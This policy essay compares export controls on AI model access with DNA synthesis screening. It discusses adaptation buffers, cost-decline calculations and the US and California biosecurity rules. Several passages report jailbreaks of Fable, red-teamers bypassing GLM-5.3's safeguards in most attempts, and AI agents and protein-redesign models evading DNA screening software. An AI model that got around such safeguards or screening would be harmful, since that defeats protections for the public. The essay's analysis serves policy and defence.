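Even if a model is a controlled item, the government has to show that somebody exported it. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model.

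Existing export controls apply most easily to a model's weights. Sending Anthropic's weights to a laboratory abroad would be an export. Giving them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco would be a "deemed export", because American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would not have affected them. It would have restricted Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some of the people needed to fix the problem.

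Individual answers might also count as exports, as explained above. But Lutnick's order named the two models without specifying any kind of answer, so it depended on the third option, that letting someone use a model over the internet is itself an export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this hard to reconcile with the department's own rules. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access does not count. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or code. The regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the version the computer runs, as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

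The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce the model's abilities, access starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology. But that argument justifies limits on bulk use far better than a ban on a single question from a foreign customer. The comparison with object code also counts against the argument.

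The order also departed from BIS's earlier advice. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS as saying that providing computational capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. Companies relied on these opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent his letter.

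Congress had been working to close the gap. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026)). The bill would let the department regulate a foreign person's remote use of a controlled item over a network if the Secretary determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The department would also have to keep the relevant committees informed of any rules it planned.

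A bill that only one chamber has passed is fairly weak evidence of what existing law means, since legislators sometimes write down powers that an agency already has. BIS's lobbying for the bill is stronger evidence, because the agency apparently thought it needed the authority. The bill had not become law by mid-November. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, it was also not among the three chip measures that congressional leaders cleared for the annual defence bill in early December.

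BIS went ahead without it. Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required a licence for advanced chips bound for a data centre that gives companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries remote use of more than 12,000,000 units of processing performance (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). That equals 2,000 chips, each rated at the EU list's threshold of 6,000. The rule is much narrower than the June order because it sets a numerical threshold and applies to customers from particular countries. BIS is also accepting public comments on it. But the rule covers hardware, so how export controls apply to model access remains as unclear as it was in June.

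### Speed against precision

The June case gives some support to governments that would rather use existing powers than wait for an AI law. The letter took effect within hours and needed no rulemaking. If the danger had been as serious as Sacks described, even a few weeks' delay could have been harmful. The pressure also led to better safeguards in 18 days. Mayer Brown adds that the department can still follow up with something more precise. It could describe the models of concern in 0Y521, a holding category on the American control list, so that every developer would know the threshold.

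Export law fitted the problem badly because it restricts access by nationality and destination, while a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. The order's terms allowed that criminal to keep using Fable but barred a hospital's security team in Toronto. Both lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart. The order also applied to only one company, although Anthropic's tests indicated that competing models could reproduce the same results. Customers had no notice and no way to appeal.

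Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argues that without broader AI safety regulation, the Commerce Department may have little to use except private, one-off orders. The lack of regulation only partly explains the directive, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have limited his letter to the countries in the provision he cited, which might have let Anthropic keep serving most of its customers.

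A duty to test models before release probably would not have prevented the dispute either. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private groups together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic warned at the launch that some jailbreaks would get through.

An earlier AI-specific rule could have set an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak must be before the government may withdraw a model, and a procedure for contesting the decision. There was no agreed measure of severity in June, and Anthropic announced work on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others only as the controls ended. Rozenshtein wants Congress to create a framework with real standards and a defined process. Anthropic had said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, so the dispute was less about whether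 the government should have this power than about how it should use it.

The order has also changed the voluntary framework that came ten days before it. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. A developer deciding whether to offer early access has to consider that BIS might impose an export ban if it declines, and BIS has published no criteria for when it would do so.

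## How fast capabilities spread and what that implies for the order

The June order cut off two models within hours, but a limit on one developer helps only until another offers the same capability. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model whose weights it planned to publish. According to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on a test of finding software flaws, though it was well behind at turning such flaws into working attacks. If restricted capabilities become freely available within months, governments have only that long to prepare other defences.

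### Frontier targets and fixed capabilities

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. A frontier target moves as the best models improve, while a fixed-capability target stays at one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid, no matter how many models reach it.

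Epoch AI research, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, suggests that the cost of training a frontier language model has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Few organisations can pay that, so a regulator knows whom to watch. But matching an older model gets cheaper every year, so more people can do it. Toner says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the lag at a year or less for the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip.

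Misuse is a fixed-capability problem because a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, even if better ones exist. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

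Toner agrees that advanced models could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them. She proposes preparing during the adaptation buffer, the period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. For cyber risks, governments could help infrastructure operators rework their security and get the best models built into defensive software before attackers have equivalent models. For biology, she suggests screening access to key services and materials, developing vaccines that work against many pathogens, and stockpiling protective equipment. She is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas as a sketch.

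Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay its end by keeping a new capability private for longer. Researchers can also bring its start forward by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, for example by running trials of how much a model helps people with tasks relevant to bioweapons. When she wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

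The speed at which capabilities spread implies that an AI-specific limit should come into force early, as a temporary measure. Work on the broader defences should begin at the same time, and those defences remain after the limit stops working.

### Nonproliferation in three layers

Toner was responding to a plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. The paper's separate proposals for rivalry between great powers rely on deterrence.

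The first layer Hendrycks and colleagues propose is chip security. Sellers of advanced chips would apply for a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Trusted companies could be exempt if they reported every resale or relocation. Officials would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras could confirm that the chips were still there. The chips could also measure signal delays to estimate their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down in an unauthorised country. Hendrycks and colleagues expect licensing to be quick to introduce because export agencies already do similar work.

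Information security protects the weights and research ideas inside AI companies. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to be able to resist well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees. They don't ask companies to be able to resist a superpower's best spies, because they think reaching that standard would take years and drive away foreign researchers. They also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models as capable as an expert virologist.

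The third layer is safeguards on models the public can use. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter questions and answers, and check the identity of customers, such as virologists, who need sensitive capabilities. Governments would test the safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues would rather hold developers legally liable than license them, because good practice changes too quickly for most agencies to prescribe it.

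The plan would introduce both kinds of rules together, since the chip measures are broader dual-use controls and the duties concerning weights and safeguards are AI-specific. No single measure has to be perfect, because a terrorist group that smuggles some chips would still need weights, and one that uses a public model would have to get past its safeguards.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. *You Can’t Export-Control the Future*, from the law and economics think tank ICLE, instead compares AI to malware because both are hard to contain and easy to adapt. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, it favours defences at the point of use. Toner is somewhat more favourable to chip controls. She considers them useless for stopping somebody with eight chips in a basement, but a more realistic way to control the frontier by limiting who can assemble hundreds of thousands.

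### Are the AI limits brief or lasting?

Hendrycks and colleagues write that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution" and that it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient, so Toner is not quite fair in reading their plan as an attempt to prevent proliferation indefinitely. Toner wants time for the same purpose.

Toner would start the other defences immediately, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that politicians may be more willing to harden infrastructure and stockpile equipment once AI is more prominent and is boosting economic growth. That may be true, but waiting would use up part of the buffer.

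The plan's limits also have no obvious end point. An international ban on publishing the weights of models that match expert virologists targets a fixed level of capability. It might be manageable while five companies can train such a model, but much harder once five hundred can. The ban could still be worth having for the first few years, but governments would need to decide in advance what they wanted in place by the time it failed. Hendrycks and colleagues say less about that than Toner does.

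Toner makes two exceptions to her argument. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil, she is pessimistic about society's chances even with a good adaptation strategy. A single threat could also overwhelm society, for instance if a new technique suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

Toner's other exception is loss of control, where the danger comes from the AI system itself. People have a lot of experience adapting to powerful tools in the wrong hands, but none with machines more capable than themselves. She doubts that adaptation would work there, and her objection to nonproliferation does not apply to controls aimed at frontier systems. So someone could accept everything she says about terrorists and still support long-lasting limits on the largest training runs, such as those MIRI supports.

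### Calculating the buffer

Suppose a task costs $1 million on the first model able to perform it, and the attackers that governments worry about can afford $10,000. If the cost falls by the same factor each year, the time until they can afford it is:

time in years = ln(starting cost / affordable cost) / ln(yearly fall)

The formula comes from dividing the starting cost by the yearly fall once per year and solving for the number of years it takes to reach the affordable cost. "Ln" is the natural logarithm.

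Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In the example, the cost of the $1 million task has to fall 100-fold, which at that rate takes ln(100) / ln(13), or about 1.8 years. If a legislature takes three years to pass a law, the cost falls about 2,200-fold (13³) in that time, to about $455.

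Even a routine update to an existing control can use up much of the buffer. The European Union took thirteen months to adopt the Australia Group's new threshold for DNA synthesizers, a period that corresponds to a 16-fold fall. American efforts to require DNA screening have taken years.

The answer depends heavily on how fast costs fall. Roodman and Bye find that they fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate declined steadily between those two figures, a 100-fold drop would take about 1.4 years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of 3.23-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark, 24.5-fold on another, and as much as 1,000-fold for some levels of performance.

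| Yearly fall in cost | Source | Time for a 100-fold drop | Drop during three years of lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | *The Price of Progress* | 3.9 years | 34-fold |
| 4.7-fold | Roodman and Bye, after two years | 3.0 years | 104-fold |
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye, average | 1.8 years | 2,200-fold |
| 24.5-fold | *The Price of Progress* | 1.4 years | 15,000-fold |
| 1,000-fold | *The Price of Progress*, highest | 8 months | 1 billion-fold |

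The formula also gives the delay from a control that makes an attack more expensive. At the average rate, a measure that raises an attacker's computing costs tenfold adds ln(10) / ln(13) years, or just under eleven months. Each further tenfold increase adds the same delay, so a government would have to keep tightening the control to hold the capability out of reach.

Epoch AI measures the cost of reaching a benchmark score, not of causing harm. Its five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess. A model that answers a biology question for a fraction of a cent does not give its user laboratory skills, equipment or a living virus. AI companies also train their models for popular benchmarks, although Hindustan Times reports that this alone cannot explain the fall in cost. For biological weapons, the calculation probably gives too short a buffer, since the non-AI steps may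 hardly get cheaper. It is less misleading for cyberattacks, which have fewer physical steps.

### A buffer of about five months

A buffer can also end when a model that anyone can download gains abilities similar to those of a restricted one, as happened with cyber capabilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, GLM-5.3 gave anyone who downloaded it a similar ability.

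This buffer ended because a second developer reached roughly the same level and published its weights. Falling costs don't explain it, since at a 13-fold yearly fall they drop only about threefold in five months. The formula works only if cost is what keeps attackers out. When access restrictions keep them out, the buffer lasts only until a capable developer decides not to restrict access.

Z.ai added safeguards, and told CNA that only verified users would get the most sensitive functions. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a direct competitor of Z.ai, so they have an interest in making open models look dangerous. But the US government's AI testing centre also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

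Hendrycks and colleagues propose chip and information security measures aimed at smugglers and thieves, but Z.ai is an established company that trained its own model. Of their proposals, only an international agreement on publishing weights would clearly have applied to Z.ai, and the agreement they suggest concerns virology.

The 10,000 vulnerabilities that defenders found are decent evidence that a short buffer is useful, but they do not show that five months was enough. Finding a flaw does not protect users until the software's owner fixes it and they install the fix.

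### Which rules to start first

AI capabilities spread faster than most equipment. Roodman and Bye find that the price of AI performance has fallen four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing, so a 100-fold drop in the cost of sequencing would take about seven years. Sequencing reads DNA rather than making it, but its price gives some idea of how quickly a successful laboratory technology gets cheaper.

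The rapid spread of AI capabilities is a reason to put AI rules first, because it makes a year's delay more harmful. But it also means that an AI limit adopted on time soon loses its value, while a control on equipment may work for decades. The AI limit should take effect first, because it is useful only before the capability spreads. Work on the slower controls should start before work on the AI limit, or at least no later, because they have to be finished before the limit fails.

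If the buffer is 1.8 years and a screening law takes three years, legislators would have to begin 1.2 years before any model had the capability. They could do that only by acting on a forecast or by adopting screening for reasons unrelated to AI. If the law were already in force, the AI limit could be shorter or unnecessary.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Acting on forecasts is hard because of what is now called the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

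Collingridge recommended choices that people can correct later, where mistakes show up quickly, do little damage and leave other options open. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. By his standard, a temporary limit on releasing a model looks better than an immediate release, because nobody can withdraw published weights, while a government can lift a limit, as Lutnick did in June after 18 days.

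Rules can also become entrenched. An agency created to license models would have staff and a budget to defend, and large companies might come to like a requirement that small rivals cannot afford. An early AI rule therefore needs an expiry date, or at least a date by which someone must justify keeping it.

The dilemma is also milder in some cases than in others. Even without predicting every use of AI, officials can see that mail-order DNA could help somebody make a known virus. They can control its sale early, with fairly good knowledge of the harm. Most general-purpose models are a harder case because their uses and abilities keep changing.

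### A model of waiting and learning

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model part of this problem mathematically. Their model economy has many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, the damage in each sector that uses it is proportional to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back.

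Society does not know whether a disaster is coming, but grows more optimistic with every year that passes without one. In one numerical example, the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes an average of 20 years to arrive. The probability falls to 17.7% after three years without a disaster and to 8.4% after twenty.

A planner should adopt the new technology in a sector once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. If both technologies suit every sector equally well, the condition is:

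N − O > pλη × [O / (ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)N / (ρ − g_N)]

N and O are the current quality of the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. p is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. ρ is the discount rate, which measures how much less people value future output, and d is the sector's damage as a multiple of its output. The left side is this year's gain. The brackets contain the two losses of a trapped sector, which are the output of the old technology and the amount by which damage exceeds the output of the new one.

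In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner adopts the new technology slowly, starting with the least dangerous sectors. They assume that the old technology improves by 2% a year, the discount rate is 4%, half the sectors cannot switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times output. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, adoption starts only after about 18 years, even in the safest sector, and full adoption takes about 40. If it improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

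Faster progress can mean that a technology should be adopted more slowly. Damage grows with capability, so faster progress increases the harm from being locked into the technology. Delay also sacrifices less, because most of the benefits lie in the future and society will still get them. When the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster progress speeds up adoption instead.

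Private firms adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, if the sectors most dangerous to society carry little risk for the firms in them. A uniform tax on AI would slow adoption in every sector but could not change this order. Taxes set separately for each sector could change it, and so could what Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, which would let sectors with low potential damage use the technology freely and make the others wait until a set date.

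This supports restricting the most dangerous uses of AI first. It is weaker evidence on whether AI rules should precede controls on other technologies, because the model contains no such controls. But Acemoglu and Lensman note that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation prevents misuse, and their condition gives a rough estimate of how much faster. With the slower growth rate, a sector where a disaster would cause damage worth three times its output should wait about 35 years before adopting AI. If DNA screening or some other downstream defence halved the damage, the wait would fall to about 24 years. An early dual-use control can therefore reduce the need for an AI limit later.

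The model has important limits, most of which Acemoglu and Lensman discuss. It assumes that society learns at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology, whereas in reality people discover problems by using it. It also assumes that the planner is indifferent to risk, which is odd when the possible harm is a catastrophe. Nobody knows the right values for most of the parameters, so the 40- and 60-year figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

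Waiting to learn makes sense only if something holds the technology back in the meantime, and that is harder to ensure for misuse. The planner can keep the technology out of a sector, but no government can make a criminal who has downloaded the weights wait 35 years. Learning is also slow. Over three years of waiting, the estimated probability of disaster falls by little more than two percentage points, while the cost of a given level of AI performance falls about 2,200-fold.

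### The preferred order of arrival

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks in what order dangerous technologies should arrive. His principle, differential technological development, is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. Superintelligence is hard to classify under this principle because it could be dangerous itself or protect against other dangerous technologies.

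Bostrom compares superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology, the ability to build machines and materials atom by atom. He argues that a safe superintelligence could help humanity manage the risks of nanotechnology, but that nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. Humanity may therefore face only one of the two dangers if superintelligence comes first, but has to survive both if nanotechnology does.

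Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and superintelligence 20%, and that a safe superintelligence would remove the nanotechnology risk. The total risk is then 20% if superintelligence comes first. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so the total risk is 28%. Bostrom concludes that there could be a case for hastening superintelligence even if it were the most dangerous technology.

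He also gives the main objection. The comparison assumes that superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives, but researchers might use extra time to learn how to control it. In the example, if the delay cut the risk from superintelligence from 20% to 10%, the total risk with nanotechnology first would be 19%, slightly lower than with superintelligence first. The two orders would be equally risky if the delay cut it to about 11%. The conclusion depends on how much safety research can achieve in the extra time, which nobody knows.

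Another objection is that a superintelligence might have to watch almost everyone almost all the time to stop people from misusing other technologies, and some people would count that as a catastrophe in itself. Bostrom's comparison also treats superintelligence as a single event, but less capable AI comes first and can speed up dangerous work in biology and other fields years before any system could protect against it. The period just before superintelligence might therefore be the most dangerous.

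Accepting Bostrom's preferred order, with superintelligence arriving before nanotechnology, does not directly settle which rules should come first. To bring about that order, governments would first restrict nanotechnology, the technology meant to arrive later. They might also adopt AI safety rules early, since the argument works only if the superintelligence is safe. MIRI wants governments to delay superintelligence, so it would have them limit AI training first.

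Governments can no longer choose the order in which AI and many of the technologies on today's control lists arrive. Companies were selling synthetic DNA and industrial fermenters long before capable chatbots existed. But governments can still decide when to tighten the rules on each technology.

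## Screening DNA orders or regulating AI models first

Biology offers the clearest choice between regulating an AI model and regulating a physical step. Someone who wants to make a virus from a computer file needs a company or a machine to turn the file into DNA. A government can limit the information about viruses that AI models provide, or it can require synthesis screening, in which suppliers check each order for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customer placing it, for signs of danger.

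### From order to vial

Customers order DNA online by typing in a sequence and paying, and a vial arrives in the post. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* (2026) puts the price at 7 to 9 cents per base pair in some cases, so a gene of 1,500 base pairs would cost $105 to $135.

Suppliers that screen DNA orders start with software that looks for *sequences of concern*, stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Under the 2024 American framework, the software compares each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the letters of DNA or RNA, with known sequences to find its best match. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, it flags the order if that match belongs to a pathogen or toxin on the federal list of regulated agents or, for international orders, on the Commerce Control List. It ignores stretches that also occur in an unregulated organism, because harmless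 microbes share many genes with dangerous relatives. An export control list therefore already helps define what DNA companies look for.

Flagged orders go to human review, in which the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA, according to Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Gammack, who runs the DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, concedes that this decision can be subjective. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers were also supposed to report orders that looked illegitimate and keep records for at least three years, according to Rutgers, one of the universities that had to apply it.

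### Why AI redesign weakens the match

Matching works if a dangerous sequence resembles a known one. But a gene is an instruction for building a protein, and quite different proteins can do the same job. AI models trained on proteins are good at finding these alternatives. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a working fluorescent protein, designed by a model called ESM3, that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. Another model produced working enzymes that shared as little as 31% of their sequence with natural proteins. These proteins are harmless, but if a model can do the same for a toxin, matching software may let the order through.

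A study in *Science* in October 2025 tested this on the software that suppliers use. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that some AI-redesigned protein sequences got past the software in computer-based tests. The researchers did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous, and a redesign that gets past the software may also stop the protein from working. Screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared.

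AI agents can now also evade screening fairly well without a specialist. ABC-Bench, a benchmark, tested agents on designing DNA fragments, evading synthesis screening and programming laboratory robots. Chan and colleagues report that every agent tested beat the median human expert on these tasks. In three laboratory experiments, a robot running scripts written by an OpenAI model assembled DNA with the expected sequences. Those experiments confirm only that the robot scripts work, because nobody built a pathogen from a sequence that had evaded screening.

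Screening could improve by predicting what a sequence does. The 2024 framework was due to adopt a standard of this kind on 13 October 2026. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued its promised guidance on how to apply the standard. A rule based on function, like a general-purpose criterion, covers new threats but is harder to apply than a list.

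### How the American rules came about

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private organisations developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the American government first issued guidance in 2010, which suppliers were free to ignore.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, covered both AI models and DNA orders. It directed the Commerce Department to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also called for a DNA-order screening framework, which *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening* describes as a way to reduce risks from the misuse of advanced AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy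 (OSTP) released the framework on 29 April 2024. The framework made buying from compliant suppliers a condition of federal funding for life sciences research, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal health-preparedness agency.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. That removed the basis for the AI reporting duty, but the screening framework survived as a separate document tied to research grants. The framework's purchasing requirement started on 26 April, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. The two measures began as a package, but screening ended up going first, apparently without anyone choosing that order.

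Nine days after the requirement started, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research. It gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework and 120 days to revise the policy on dual-use research. OSTP missed both deadlines by a long way. Legis1 (2026) reports that in July 2026, Congress's researchers could not determine whether OSTP had completed either task.

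The research policy, released later that month, prohibits federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which includes experiments that make a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), it replaces an approach based mainly on lists of pathogens with one based on the risk of harmful outcomes. Wain-Hobson (2026) notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that purely computational work remains unrestricted unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern". The policy's only provision for the overlap between AI and biology is an interagency group to monitor developments.

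Congress was meanwhile considering a broader rule, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced on 29 January 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require screening by everyone who sells synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, to people in the United States. Suppliers would have to check both sequences and customers, and auditors would test them at random with fake suspicious orders. Companies that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000, and individuals up to $500,000. The bill calls screening a "stopgap" while the government prepares a full biosecurity strategy.

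On 3 June, researchers, former officials and company leaders published an open letter asking Congress to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI were among those who signed it (The Decoder, *AI can now coach amateur virologists*). The signatories wanted a law passed in the current session and called screening one of the most effective and least restrictive biosecurity measures available. Senator Jon Ossoff quoted the letter when he wrote to OSTP three weeks later (Senator Ossoff's office, 2026).

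This support is partly self-interested. A DNA law places almost no burden on an AI company, and a chief executive who supports one can look responsible without accepting limits on models. But executives of American DNA manufacturers, which would have to do the screening, signed too, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Their motive is partly commercial, since a supplier that skips screening can win orders from one that doesn't.

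The House instead passed H.R. 3029 in July, which directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to help develop voluntary standards (House Science Committee, *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*). Another House bill, H.R. 10197, on DNA synthesis security, followed on 31 August but is still in committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). In September, members of the House biotechnology caucus said they would not push new legislation before the end of the year, according to Legis1.

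### What binds whom

OSTP released its replacement framework on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone receiving federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with NIST-verified software, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

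Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. A grantee that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The requirements phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027.

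The policy still does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. California's AB 1864, which the governor signed on 30 September, covers some of them. It applies to anyone who makes synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in California or sells them to customers there, whoever funds the customer. Violations can cost up to $5,000 a day. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) has no general start date, so the law should take effect on 1 January 2027, like most California laws signed this year.

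California based its law on the federal framework of September 2024 and specified that later federal versions would not change the law. Five weeks after the governor signed it, the federal government replaced that framework. California also delayed until October 2027 any part of the framework due to start on or after 13 October 2026, including the change in the screening window from 200 nucleotides to 50. Suppliers will therefore have to follow two versions of the rules, and only the state legislature can update the older one.

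Suppose a supplier in Texas sells DNA to three customers. A university in Houston with federal grants will have to use a certified supplier. A privately funded start-up in Los Angeles can buy only from a supplier that complies with the California law. A privately funded start-up in Houston falls under neither rule, so the supplier can legally fill its order without screening the sequence.

| Measure | Who must comply | Status in early December 2026 |
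|---|---|---|
| AI reporting under Executive Order 14110 | Developers of the largest models and of large biological models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Federal policy of November 2026 (Nuclear Threat Initiative) | Recipients of federal life sciences funding and, through them, their suppliers | Phasing in until October 2027 |
| AB 1864 (GovBuddy) | Makers and sellers of synthetic DNA and benchtop machines in California | Law; should apply from January 2027 |
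| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (U.S. Congress) | Every supplier to customers in the United States | Before the Senate |
| H.R. 3029 (House Science Committee) | Nobody; it would create voluntary standards | Passed by the House |

No federal statute yet requires screening of DNA orders, although California passed a law on frontier AI in 2025 (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). In September 2026, the White House answered calls for AI rules with a voluntary accord under which technology companies would "self-police" (CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*). In biology, federal policy has dealt with experiments first and DNA purchases second, and has hardly touched AI models.

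Abroad, the United Kingdom issued screening guidance in October 2024, which Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* lists along with an international technical standard. The European Union and New Zealand also have initiatives, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026). The Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapons but does not tell suppliers which orders to refuse. Hopkins thinks American rules may spread screening to other countries, because foreign suppliers would have to adopt it to sell to American customers.

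### The case for starting with DNA

Screening is cheap compared with most security measures. In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and they expect a broadly similar result in the United States. The ratio must depend heavily on how likely an attack is, which nobody knows. Gammack, whose company pays for screening, says it is costly to run and delays some orders, but he still wants it to be mandatory.

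A DNA screening law would also burden fewer people than restrictions on AI models. Most people never order synthetic DNA, but a model that refuses too many biology questions annoys medical students and nurses. The Senate bill would limit the burden further by exempting clearly harmless products from customer checks and offering faster review to universities with a good record.

Screening DNA orders works whatever model the customer used, which is probably its main advantage because so many biological tools are already public. Chan and colleagues describe an analysis that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source, so a new licensing law could not recall them.

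Safeguards inside an open model can also fail. Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA, and its developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Other researchers then trained it further on data from 110 such viruses, after which it showed a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. A compute threshold designed for frontier chatbots would probably miss many such specialised models, which is presumably why Executive Order 14110 set a threshold a thousand times lower for biological models.

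### What screening would miss

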